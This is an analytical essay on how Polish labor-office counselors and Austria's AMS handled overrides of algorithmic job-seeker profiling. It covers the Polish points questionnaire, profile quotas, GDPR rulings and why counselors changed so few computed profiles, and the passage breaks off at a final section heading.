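# Counselor Overrides of Job-Seeker Profiling in Poland and Austria

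## Job-seeker profiling and the counselor's power to decide

A public employment service is the state or local agency that registers unemployed people, pays their benefits and helps them find work. Many of these agencies use software to sort job seekers into groups based on data about them, which is called profiling. The group affects what help a person can get. Poland used such a system from 2014 to 2019. Austria built one and planned to introduce it nationwide in January 2021, but never did. Both systems had three groups and left the final decision to the counselor, the employee who interviews the job seeker. The counselor could accept the computed group or override it by choosing another.

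### What employment services ration

In Poland, this work is done by county labor offices, which have belonged to local government since 2000. The labor ministry can draft rules and supply the offices' software, but it cannot order them to give a training place to one person rather than another (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). Austria has a single national body, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), which carries out the federal government's labor-market policy. According to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the law requires the AMS to match workers and vacancies as fully as it can, keep costs down, and ensure that groups at particular risk of unemployment get suitable support. These duties can conflict, since the people at most risk may also be the most expensive to help.

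Besides cash benefits, the agencies offer active programs such as training, subsidized jobs, internships and counseling. Since the 1990s, many rich countries have required people to take part in these programs to receive unemployment benefit. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) summarizes evaluations that find small positive effects on average, with large differences between programs and between kinds of participant. It also cites research from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which the agencies' assignments of people to programs worked about as well as random assignment. If that is right, a better method of assignment could get more people into work for the same money, which is probably the best argument for profiling.

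Places in Poland's active programs were tightly rationed. When the ministry began work on profiling in 2012, more than two million people were registered as unemployed, a rate of 13.4 percent. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of the registered unemployed had received any active program. The law named priority groups, but by the eve of the reform these covered around 90 percent of the unemployed, so priority status gave almost no guidance and office staff chose whom to help. Caseloads were also heavy because registration brought free public health insurance. Only 17 percent of the unemployed drew unemployment benefit, and the offices complained that many people registered for the insurance alone. The ministry tried to separate insurance from registration but could not persuade the finance ministry. More money for programs was also hard to find. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, profiling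 was the remaining way to redraw the target groups and regain some control over how local offices allocated places.

Outside Poland, the usual justification for profiling is efficiency. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a comparison written for the OECD, describes the aim as avoiding deadweight, meaning money spent on people who would have found work anyway. That is a reason to give less help to people with the best prospects, but it doesn't settle how much to give people whose prospects are very poor. Most countries that profile job seekers give this last group the most help. Austria planned to concentrate on its middle group instead, and Poland reserved most programs for its own middle group, profile II.

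Austria reasoned that expensive programs would barely change outcomes for people with very good or very bad prospects. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had shown this. A forecast of whether someone will find work does not estimate whether a course would help them find it, and two people with the same forecast may respond differently to the same course. The objection is strong, and it bears on the counselor's role, because an hour's conversation may reveal something no employment forecast contains about what a particular person would gain from a course.

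### Judgment, points and predictions

Agencies have three basic methods of sorting, and many combine them.

The oldest approach to profiling is to let the counselor judge. At the time of the OECD comparison, German counselors interviewed each newly unemployed person for about an hour and then classed them as easy or hard to integrate into the labor market. Estonia also gave its counselors full discretion and funded training to help them use it well.

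An agency can instead set fixed rules. Until October 2018, the Flemish service in Belgium aimed to reach job seekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. Such a rule is easy to understand, and the government can change it quickly. Desiere and colleagues point out that the Flemish rule also reflected political priorities more than risk, since a young person in Flanders was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling. Poland also used fixed rules, but they were far more complex. Job seekers received points for their answers to a questionnaire, and the total determined their profile. The OECD comparison warned that both counselors and job seekers may find the results of such complex rules hard to understand.

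Austria chose statistical profiling, which uses the records of earlier job seekers. A model finds which characteristics were associated with finding work and uses them to estimate a new person's probability of finding it. Austria's system, the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), used data such as age, gender, education, health limitations and previous employment to place people in groups with high, medium or low chances.

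Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the Polish ministry had made no attempt to estimate anyone's chances of employment, although its points superficially resemble the Austrian results. A Polish counselor who rejected a profile was therefore disputing the weights that officials had attached to certain answers, and no later event could show that those weights were correct. A counselor who rejects an Austrian result is disputing a forecast, and the agency can check later whether the counselor or the forecast was more accurate.

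There is little evidence on whether counselors or models judge better. In a Swiss pilot in the canton of Fribourg, counselors estimated how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, and researchers compared these estimates with a model's predictions and with what happened. Counselors guessed too low on average and put too many people in the middle of the range. The model made the same mistakes to a lesser degree and was accurate in about 60 percent of cases. In a Swedish study, the model identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment but also raised many false alarms, so it and the counselors made about the same number of errors in total. Both results have limitations, as Desiere and colleagues note. The Swiss data cut off unemployment spells at 150 days, and the Swedish counselors may have seen the tool's output before giving their own opinion. In these studies, models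 did better than counselors at some tasks but still misclassified many people.

Governments have drawn different conclusions from this. In Ireland and the United States, the score helped determine who was called in and when. Swedish and Danish counselors could choose not to use the tool. Austria and the Netherlands took a middle course in which the system produced a result for each person and the counselor could overrule it. Poland did much the same, but counselors who departed from the computed profile had to give a reason.

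### Three powers that go by the name of discretion

The standard account of why counselors have discretion comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who coined the term "street-level bureaucrat" for public employees, such as teachers, police officers and employment counselors, who deal with citizens directly and decide their cases. General rules never quite fit individual cases, so these employees must decide how to apply them, and their decisions together become the policy that citizens experience. Lipsky held that this work needs judgment that nobody can program. Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022), in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, leave that claim open but agree that something is lost when an agency reduces a case to its data. They also make clear that discretion lets in counselors' assumptions and prejudices, so two people in the same position may get different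 treatment depending on their counselor.

Computers change how counselors use this latitude. Considine and colleagues borrow the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for offices where staff still meet the public but every contact runs through a computer system. If the system itself makes the decisions, the term is "system-level bureaucracy." In a screen-level office, managers can look up any record at any time, and employees, knowing this, tend to keep closer to the rules. Managers can therefore see an override, whereas they could not see a private judgment made in an interview. Poland's offices were screen-level, and Austria's would have been.

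Discussions of whether counselors "keep their discretion" under profiling often run together powers that are better kept apart. Suppose a man of 54, a warehouse worker with a bad back, lands in the lowest group. His counselor learns that a local firm would take him on if he had a forklift license. She might have any of these powers:

- **Choosing the data entered.** If the system relies on her account of his motivation or availability, she can word that account so that the total comes out differently.
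- **Changing the result.** She can leave the data as they are and move him to another group, with her name on the change.
- **Deciding what help follows.** She can leave him in the lowest group and pay for the forklift course anyway.

Only the course matters to the man, and any of the three might get him into it, but they differ a good deal for the agency. Its statistics show overrides but not carefully chosen answers, which may look exactly like honest ones. If the counselor can fund the course whatever group he is in, the group is only advice and she may never need to override it.

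The two countries distributed these powers differently. Polish counselors entered many of the answers during the interview and could change the computed profile. But they could not ignore its consequences, because the statute tied each profile to a range of programs, and people in profile III had no right to any of the regular ones. A counselor could not have offered the forklift course until the profile changed. In Austria the model ran on administrative records, so counselors had less room to influence the result through the data. The AMS gave counselors their authority later in the process, when they were to discuss the computed chances with the job seeker, make their own assessment, and settle on a plan of support.

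### Why the law cares about the human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for instance where a statute authorizes the automated decision and provides safeguards for the people concerned.

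An agency may therefore compute a score and show it to a counselor who then decides for herself. If the score alone determines the decision and the consequences are serious, the agency needs one of the exceptions. Losing access to training can plausibly count as serious for someone out of work, in which case whether the agency needs an exception depends largely on whether the decision is based "solely" on the score. Giving a counselor authority over the result seems to take the whole procedure outside the article, so any agency has a reason to write that authority into its guidelines, whether or not anyone expects counselors to use it.

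The central dispute over AMAS was how far the counselor's power to decide goes. The Austrian data protection authority accepted that internal guidelines gave counselors the final decision, but objected that in individual cases the decision might still rest on the computed result alone. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court held that automated processing can itself be the prohibited decision when it plays a decisive role in what follows, even if a human is nominally involved. Since then, someone has had to establish what the human contributes, not just that a human is part of the procedure.

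The Polish system ended after the Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data to be collected. Article 22 of the GDPR, which began to apply four years after the system started, was not the reason.

### Two systems, 2012 to 2025

The Polish dates come from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. The court record covers Austria up to 2023, and Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) covers the last ruling.

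| Date | Poland | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | The ministry starts work on profiling | |
| July–September 2013 | 24 labor offices test the questionnaire | |
| March–May 2014 | Parliament amends the employment statute; the minister issues the profiling regulation | |
| 2016 | An administrative court confirms that the scoring formula is public information | The AMS starts to develop AMAS |
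| 2018 | The Constitutional Tribunal rules against the legal basis | A pilot begins late in the year |
| 2019 | The government withdraws profiling | |
| August 2020 | | The data protection authority bans AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory |
| December 2020 | | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban |
| December 2023 | | The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annuls that decision |
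| September 2025 | | The Federal Administrative Court again finds for the AMS |

The last Austrian ruling changed nothing in the employment offices. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted everything connected with AMAS in the fall of 2020, and that AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the ruling that the agency would not revive the system.

Poland used profiling for years, but its system was struck down on a legal point other than the counselor's role. Austrian courts did examine that role, but they had only a pilot to go on. Polish counselors changed fewer than 4 percent of computed profiles. This could mean that they agreed with the system, that they had no time to argue with it, or that they had already adjusted the answers to get the profile they wanted. The rate alone therefore does not show when the right to override a profile makes a difference for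 job seekers.

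## How the Polish questionnaire turned answers into a profile

The Polish questionnaire had 24 questions and was part of SyriuszStd, the software that county labor offices used for most of their work. Each answer carried points. The software added them up, compared the total with fixed limits and recommended profile I, II or III. A counselor could then accept or change the profile.

The statute required only that the help be appropriate to the person's needs, and did not mention questions or points. The labor minister's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), required the offices to analyze each person's situation and chances in terms of "distance from the labor market" and readiness to enter or return to it. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the regulation listed fifteen factors under these two headings but did not specify their relative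 importance. Under the law alone, an office could have weighed the factors differently for each person, but the questionnaire fixed the same weights for everyone.

### From 24 answers to one recommendation

Eight of the answers came from the office's records: sex, age, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and how often the person had turned down help or missed appointments. The counselor entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from ready-made options. The software produced a profile only after every question had an answer, and anyone who refused to take part lost their status as unemployed.

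An answer could score from 0 to 8 points, and points counted against the person. A high total meant low "employment potential," the quality that the labor ministry wanted to measure. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2020), in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, list the points for many of the answers, and Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, supply a few more. This is a selection:

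| Subject | Points by answer |
|---|---|
| Education | higher 0; lower secondary or less 8 |
| Foreign languages | none 7 |
| Time out of work | under 6 months 0; 12 to 24 months 2; 24 months or more 6 |
| Age | 25 to 39 0; under 25 1; 50 or over 5 |
| Disability | none 0; severe 5 |
| Sex | man 0; woman 1 |
| Place of residence | city 0; village far from the labor market 5 |
| Main reason for registering | help with finding work, or training 0; unemployment benefit 2; health insurance 4; social assistance 5; pre-retirement benefit 8 |
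| Prospects of finding work soon | good, or good with the office's support 0; none, so the office should find the job 7 |
| Earliest start | immediately 0; cannot say 8 |
| A minimum-wage job or no job | take the job 0; take it on certain conditions 1; stay out of work 7 |
| Reason to work, apart from the income | keeping active, or personal development 0; supporting oneself or a family 1; none 2; other people expect it 6 |

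The first seven rows describe a person's circumstances. The rest are about attitudes, and their points reflect a view of what an unemployed person ought to want. Someone who came to the office for training got no points, while someone who came for health insurance got 4. Another question was whether the person would have registered if they already had insurance from another source, and a "no" added another 4. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 41 percent of the people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave insurance as their main reason.

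One question was about what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. Under the ministry's handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a good sign. The options included moving house, working abroad, commuting for more than an hour and a half and working without a contract. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that nobody was legally required to accept any of the first three, and that working without a contract contradicted the Labor Code.

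Once the answers were in, the software formed two sums. Age, schooling, place of residence and similar facts counted toward distance from the labor market, which can be written as *D*. Answers about motives and effort counted toward readiness, *R*, although a high *R* meant that the person was less ready. The software multiplied the sums by coefficients and combined them in a linear function, so the final score had roughly this form:

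*S* = *aD* + *bR*

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur mention the coefficients *a* and *b* but give no values for them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a plain total with no coefficients, which is what the formula becomes if both are 1. They report that a person with up to 22 points went into profile I, one with 23 to 59 into profile II, and one with 60 or more into profile III. Totals could range from 0 to 155, but no woman could score 0 because every woman started with one point.

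### A worked example

Suppose the 54-year-old warehouse worker from the previous section speaks no foreign language and has been out of work for more than two years. If both coefficients are 1, he would get 5 points for age, 7 for languages and 6 for time out of work from his records, for a total of 18. If all his other answers scored zero, he would be in profile I, the group the system treated as easiest to employ.

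But he left school after the lower-secondary stage, which adds 8 points. He now has 26 and is in profile II before the counselor has asked him anything. In the interview he says he lives in a village a long way from any employer (5 points). He registered mainly for the health insurance (4) and would not have come if his wife's insurance had covered him (4). He sees no chance of finding work and thinks the office should find him a job (7). He has not written a CV in the past month (4) and cannot say when he could start (8). This brings him to 58.

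Suppose his remaining answers score zero, apart from the one about his reasons for working. If he mentions supporting his family, he gets 1 point, and his total of 59 keeps him in profile II. If he says that only the income matters to him, he gets 2 points, and his total of 60 puts him in profile III. His access to the forklift course would then depend on how he explained his wish to earn money. A woman with the same record and answers would have one more point, so she would be in profile III even if she mentioned supporting her family.

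### What each profile opened and closed

People in profile I could use the offices' job placement service. The statute also allowed them some other kinds of help, such as training or money to start a business, in "justified" cases. People in profile II could get the full range of help, including training, internships, subsidized jobs and start-up money, as far as the local budget allowed. They also had the most obligations, and those who refused to cooperate could lose their registration and everything that came with it.

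People in profile III had no right to any regular program. The law allowed them only services that the office bought from outside contractors and two kinds of optional program, which most offices rarely ran. Three studies found this help hard to get, and Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support was helping to entrench unemployment in the group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the problem may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), a summary by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, reports that many people came to see their profile as a barrier to a particular kind of help.

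Profile III's one advantage was that people kept their free health insurance without having to look for work or face penalties for not looking. That made it the best of the three profiles for someone who had registered only for the insurance. Flaszyńska writes that once the questions had begun to circulate online, some people gave answers intended to get them into it. Profile III therefore included both people who wanted the office to leave them alone and those who most needed its help, and the office offered very little to either group.

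Flaszyńska also reports what kinds of help offices gave in each profile over the whole life of the system. The table groups her figures. They are shares of all help given within a profile, so they do not show how many people received it.

| Kind of help | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a job | 59.2% | 43.8% | 30.6% |
| Interviews, advice and information | 29.8% | 35.6% | 61.5% |
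| Referral to an internship | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Money to start a business | 5.0% | 3.2% | not listed |
| Vocational training | 0.4% | 0.5% | not listed |

In profile III, job referrals were to special programs or supported employment, and most of the other help consisted of conversations. The difference between the profiles is clearest for internships, which made up a tenth of the help in profile II and under one percent in profile III. Vocational training was so rare in every profile that being placed in profile II gave people less than the statute suggests. They could apply for training, but for most applicants, getting it still depended on whether there was money left.

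The ministry said that limiting help in profile I would stop offices from spending their budgets on people who hardly needed help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska doubted this because the rule allowed exceptions in justified cases. Flaszyńska's figures support them to some extent, since start-up money made up a larger share of the help in profile I than in profile II. But profile I was so small that the sums cannot have been large.

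The profile also determined the maximum length of each person's individual action plan, which was 180 days in profile I, 540 in profile II and 720 in profile III. The office had to contact the person at least once every 60 days, but a phone call, letter or email was enough. People in profile III, who were furthest from work, could have the longest plans but had the least help available to include in them.

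### Why the ministry wanted a formula

Before 2014, counselors largely chose whom to help. Critics said that nobody could see how they chose, that practice differed from county to county, and that offices favored people with better skills, who would make the offices' results look good. The ministry agreed with much of this, and its handbook warned of a "subjectivization error" when staff allocated programs without a mathematical tool. A shared questionnaire was meant to make the criteria uniform and divide money on what the ministry called rational and measurable grounds.

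This was a reasonable goal. If two people with the same history live in neighboring counties and only one gets an internship, the other deserves a better explanation than the local office's habits. A points system can also be easier to check than a counselor's impression if the points are public. Poland's were secret until a leak and a lawsuit made them public. The ministry said it kept them secret because people would otherwise tailor their answers.

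In 2015 the ministry reported that the formula had made employees' criteria and decisions much more uniform. That is probably true, but any formula, even a bad one, will have this effect if most counselors follow it. More uniform decisions are an improvement only if the common standard is at least as good as the judgments it replaces.

In a spring 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, which Flaszyńska summarizes, about 45 percent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21 percent found it hard to say. Nearly 88 percent thought that the law had assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. The offices objected more to these consequences than to profiling itself, which suggests that many would have accepted the questionnaire if it had restricted people's access to help less.

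The ministry also had motives it did not advertise. Money and staff were short, and many people registered only for insurance. The ministry could not get the insurance law changed, and some of the designers told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur that the questionnaire was a practical way around it.

### Shares fixed in advance

The size of each profile was a target rather than a finding about how much help people needed. An internal report from 2013 stated that the shares of profiles I, II and III should come as close as possible to 20, 60 and 20 percent, citing "practical, economic and strategic considerations" and the experience of the people involved.

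A 20-60-20 target is easy to hit by ranking everyone in a test group by their points and drawing one line after the first fifth and another after the fourth, whatever the points mean. The ministry's team did something similar. Using data on some 6,600 people from a pilot in 24 offices, it tried versions of the formula until one gave the split it wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found no statistical analysis connecting the boundaries with people's needs, which the statute required the offices to consider.

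The 60 percent target determined who would have access to the main programs. Under the old rules, about 90 percent of the unemployed had belonged to a priority group. The new target reduced this share to 60 percent without parliament having to remove single parents or the over-50s from the priority list.

After the first months of profiling, the ministry changed its target shares to 15-70-15 and worked out new points and boundaries to produce them, which came into use in 2015. It gave counselors' corrections up to then as one reason for moving the boundaries, so their few overrides had some influence on the whole system. The ministry estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people." The statute and the regulation did not change, and neither parliament nor the public knew that the target had existed.

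The real shares matched neither plan:

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Target from 2015 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Actual, at the end of each year, 2015 to 2019 | about 2% | 63–68% | 29–35% |

Profile II was close to its target, but profile III was about twice as large as planned and profile I almost disappeared. A fixed boundary gives the intended shares only while the people who fill in the questionnaire resemble those in the test data, and the two groups soon differed. Flaszyńska attributes the shift mainly to the economic recovery. As jobs became easier to find, people with good prospects left the register, and those who remained had higher totals.

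Flaszyńska puts the average share of profile II at 80 percent, well above the year-end figures. The difference may arise because her figure counts the profiles that offices assigned over a year, while the year-end figures count everyone registered on December 31. People in profile III tended to stay registered for a long time, so they make up a larger share of the year-end count. On either figure, far fewer people were in profile I than the ministry had intended.

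### Most of the formula came before the law

One might expect officials to pass a law first and then write software to apply it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur reconstructed the order of events from ministry papers, interviews and a dated email exchange, and found that the software came first:

| Date | Questionnaire and formula | Statute and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
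| January 31, 2013 | First version, with questions and provisional points | |
| March 2013 | Draft questionnaire complete | |
| July 2013 | Pilot begins | Draft statute published (July 31) |
| December 2013 | Final paper version, set to give 20-60-20 (soon after December 9–10) | Draft regulation published (December 30) |
| March 14, 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute |
| May 14, 2014 | | Minister issues the regulation |
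| May 27, 2014 | Profiling begins in the labor offices | |
| 2015 | New points and boundaries for 15-70-15 | No change |

The regulation's list of fifteen factors therefore described, in general terms, a questionnaire that already existed. One of the questionnaire's designers said the team never saw an outline of the law, because it was "top secret," and had to work "a bit in the dark."

Ministry officials designed the questionnaire with managers and counselors from eight labor offices. They had read some research on profiling but relied mostly on their own experience. At first, each answer had a letter, *a*, *b* or *c*, and a person would go into the profile whose letter came up most often. When the team switched to points, it chose the values through discussion. A statistician joined later to make the questionnaire more reliable and produce the required shares.

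The points came from other practitioners, including counselors, who had argued about them in meetings. Overruling the national system was therefore less presumptuous than it can seem, even for a counselor who had known the job seeker for only a few minutes. A counselor who thought that 7 points for speaking no foreign language was absurd for a warehouse job had no reason to assume that anyone had calculated the number.

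### What the points measured

The ministry nevertheless presented the questionnaire as a scientific instrument, with "variables," a pilot and satisfactory reliability tests. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues therefore examined it by the standards of such instruments.

The Polish ministry used the methods of psychometrics, which measures traits that nobody can observe directly. A mathematics test, for example, measures ability through pupils' answers, because pupils with more ability solve more problems. In the same way, the ministry treated job seekers' answers to the questionnaire as evidence of their employment potential. Austria's agency instead forecast employment, and such forecasts can be checked later.

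In such a model, the trait causes the answers. That makes some sense for readiness, since a person who is eager to work will probably send out more applications. But it is backward for distance from the labor market, because a person's age and years of schooling help determine that distance. A sensible index could add up a person's obstacles without assuming a common cause. But then there would be no reason to expect the obstacles to occur together, and the ministry's main test of quality was whether they did.

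That test was Cronbach's alpha, a number that shows how closely the answers on a scale vary together. For a scale of *k* questions, it is

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *sum of the variances of the single questions* / *variance of the total*)

Variance measures how widely the points are spread among people. If two questions each have a variance of 4 and their answers are unrelated, the variance of the total is 8 and alpha is zero. If each person gets the same points on both questions, the variance of the total is 16 and alpha is 1. By convention, a scale needs an alpha of about 0.7 to count as reliable, but the ministry's team accepted 0.6.

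In the 2013 pilot, the readiness scale had an alpha of only 0.395. A value that low can mean that the questions do not measure a single thing, but the team responded by changing the points for each answer. Since the points were arbitrary, the team could try other values and keep those that made the answers agree better. By May 2014, alpha for readiness was above 0.7. Alpha for the distance scale was still under 0.6 in December 2014. A simulation with another set of points gave 0.661, and the ministry then adopted most of those points.

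This may be why some of the points look odd. Speaking no foreign language counted 7 points against a job seeker, compared with 6 for two years without work and 5 for being over 50, although labor market research gives good reason to worry about long unemployment and age. People with little schooling often speak no foreign language, so giving many points to both answers will tend to raise alpha, even if languages make no difference to anyone's chance of a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call the procedure data torture, a term from the methodological literature for working on data until they give the desired result.

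They also show that the questionnaire did not meet the conditions under which alpha is accurate. For example, every question on a scale should reflect the trait to the same degree, but sex could add at most 1 point and education as many as 8. Some of these faults make alpha too low and others can push it in either direction, so the scales may have been more consistent than the ministry's figures suggest. I think this part of the critique is far less serious than the missing test of validity.

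A scale is valid if it measures what its makers say it does, which a high alpha does not establish. A scale made up of height, shoe size and glove size would have an excellent alpha but would not measure employment potential. The ministry could have tested the Polish scales by predicting how their totals would relate to other measures, for instance that people with low totals would find work sooner, and then checking. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found no such test. The ministry instead cited the small number of profiles that counselors had changed.

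These problems are less damaging if the questionnaire is seen as a rule for rationing internships rather than as a measurement. A government can use points to decide who gets priority without first identifying a hidden trait in people, and the questionnaire was a crude but workable way to do this. But a rationing rule is a political choice, and the people who adopt it should have to defend it in public. The ministry avoided that debate by calling the questionnaire a measurement. It also gave counselors a reason to defer to the result that they would not have had if they had known it was a set of priorities.

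In psychometric theory, every observed score is the true value plus some error, which can come from a misunderstood question or a bad day. The Polish software treated each total as exact. Under the published cut-offs, a person with 59 points could apply for the regular programs and a person with 60 could not, though no test of this kind can tell two such people apart. Near the cut-offs, then, the judgment of a counselor who had talked to the person was at least as good a basis for choosing the profile as the score.

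## Why Polish counselors rarely changed the computed profile

Polish counselors could replace any computed profile with another, but in the first months they hardly ever did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), report that counselors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, a figure from a letter that the labor ministry sent to the heads of the labor offices in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report that counselors accepted 99.4 percent of computed profiles in the first half-year, which is almost certainly the same finding. They write that the system came close to making the decisions automatically at that stage.

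Counselors may have agreed with the software, or they may have disagreed and left the result alone. The evidence suggests that both happened.

### How few changes there were

According to the labor ministry's monitoring report, *Sprawozdanie z monitoringu realizacji nowelizacji ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia* (2015), the 315 offices that sent in data profiled 2,239,503 people between May 27 and December 31, 2014. If the rate of 0.58 percent holds for the whole period, counselors changed about 13,000 of those profiles.

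About half of the counselors never changed a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues put the share at 51.7 percent and report that in 32 percent of offices no counselor made a change. According to the 2018 article, 49.3 percent of counselors changed a profile at least once. The two shares of counselors add up to 101 percent, so one of them must be slightly off.

The offices that made no changes are harder to explain. There were 234 unemployed people per counselor in 2014, and about 1.55 million people with a profile were on the register at the end of that year. This implies some 6,600 counselors, or about twenty in an average office. If counselors had decided independently, even an office with ten of them would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of making no changes, yet nearly a third of offices made none. Counselors in the same office must therefore have behaved alike, probably because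 they shared something, such as a manager's instructions.

By the same rough numbers, the average counselor profiled 340 people in seven months and changed two of the results. Counselors who changed any results changed about four each.

People in profile III had the most to gain from a change, because it could open the regular programs to them. The offices placed 532,803 people in profile III in this period. Even if all 13,000 changes had moved someone from profile III to profile II, only 2.4 percent of the people the software had put in profile III would have benefited. The real share was probably lower, since counselors also moved people into profile III. In one office, the researchers heard that homeless people should end up there whatever their score, because the questionnaire had no answer for homelessness.

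These figures probably leave out people whose profile changed because they were profiled again. Under the labor minister's regulation, an office could profile someone again if their situation changed during their action plan, and had to do so if the plan ended without a job. This was a new assessment of changed facts rather than a correction of the software's result. It was also slow, since a plan in profile III could run for 720 days before the office had to profile the person again.

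The override rate rose later but stayed low. The often repeated figure of under 4 percent comes from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). The paper used ministry evaluations covering 2014, 2015 and the first three quarters of 2016, so the figure probably describes those years rather than the whole life of the system. For the final years, the best evidence is counselors' self-reports.

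### What counselors did when a result seemed wrong

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed staff in 190 labor offices. They divided the country's offices into four groups by local unemployment rate, drew offices from each group, and randomly picked one employee who did profiling in each office. They based the questions on their earlier in-depth research in four counties. Among other things, they asked what the employee did when the computed profile seemed inaccurate.

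| When the result seemed wrong, the counselor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| never changed it | 9% |
| mostly did not change it | 24% |
| changed it about half the time | 9% |
| mostly changed it | 40% |
| always changed it | 18% |

A third of the respondents usually or always left in place a profile they thought was wrong, even though the rules gave counselors the final decision. With 190 respondents, the true share could be about seven percentage points higher or lower, but it would be large either way.

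But most respondents said they usually corrected results that seemed wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the low rate of changes. Suppose "mostly" means three times out of four and "mostly not" means one time in four. The average respondent would then have changed nearly 60 percent of the results that seemed wrong. If counselors changed fewer than 4 percent of all profiles, fewer than 7 percent can have seemed wrong to them. For the system's first months, from late May 2014, the same calculation gives 1 percent.

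An error rate of one percent is not believable. In 2015 the ministry revised the points and boundaries, and it expected the revision to change the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Flaszyńska reports that the Supreme Audit Office found problems with the questionnaire in most of the offices it inspected. Job seekers had trouble understanding some questions, and staff were unsure how to interpret the suggested answers, which could lead to an unsuitable profile.

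Several things could explain the gap. Practice may have changed between 2014 and 2019. Some respondents may have described what they thought a good counselor would do. Others may have avoided a wrong result by adjusting the answers before the software computed the profile, which would not show up as a change. And a counselor who spent only a few minutes with each person may often have had no opinion about the profile.

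Many counselors probably agreed with the sorting. In January 2020, half a year after the government abolished profiling, Flaszyńska asked all 340 labor offices how they now identified people who were far from the labor market, and 317 replied. One office had introduced its own letters, with A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. Another wrote A next to active people and B next to those far from work. These two offices evidently still found such categories useful when nobody required them. But all 317 said they could identify people far from the labor market without the old system.

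### Automation bias and its limits

Automation bias is the usual explanation when people follow a computer's advice too readily. It is the tendency to give an automated recommendation too much weight, and so to overlook or discount evidence against it. A counselor with this bias would see that the warehouse worker had 60 points and belonged in profile III, and would stop considering whether a course might help him.

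Automation bias cannot be the whole explanation, because many counselors did not believe the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in their 2022 article that employees were reluctant to overrule the system even though they were critical of it. The survey question covered only results that had seemed wrong, so the third of respondents who usually left such results alone had noticed a problem and decided not to act on it.

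The survey does not cover errors that counselors never noticed, and automation bias may have been important in those cases. The ministry had presented the questionnaire as a scientific instrument, which would have encouraged counselors to trust it. Measuring the effect of this bias would have required comparing the profiles with independent judgments of the same people.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on mental limitations of this kind and paid too little attention to the setting in which people work. She studied the Polish system and identified four groups of factors that shaped how staff supervised it, relating to policy, organization, professionalism and technology. The 2022 article discussed policy, organization and differences between individuals.

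Every labor office used the same software under the same statute, so technology and national policy may explain why the rate of changes was low everywhere, but not why staff in some offices made changes while staff in others made none. Explaining that difference requires looking at how the offices were run and how counselors understood their job.

### A reason to type and a warning to read

Counselors could accept the computed profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification into the system. The software also displayed a message, highlighted in green, that the counselor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system."

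Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give two reasons why this put counselors off. Writing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it afterwards.

The time needed to write justifications seems unlikely to explain why counselors changed so few profiles. If each justification took two minutes, writing one would have been a nuisance in an interview of about five minutes with people queuing outside. But a counselor who changed one profile in twenty, many times the actual rate, would have written 17 justifications in seven months, which is about half an hour of typing.

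Fear of inspection is a more plausible explanation. A counselor who replaced a computed profile was responsible if the new one turned out badly, and her reasons were on file, whereas anyone who complained about a bad profile she had accepted could blame the formula. The 2022 article cites a ministry report on why counselors changed profiles in 2014.

Still, the ministry could not give orders to the county offices, so a counselor probably had more to fear from her own manager than from the ministry. Since every office received the same warning, nobody can say how many more profiles counselors would have changed without it.

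### Rules that gave little reason for a change

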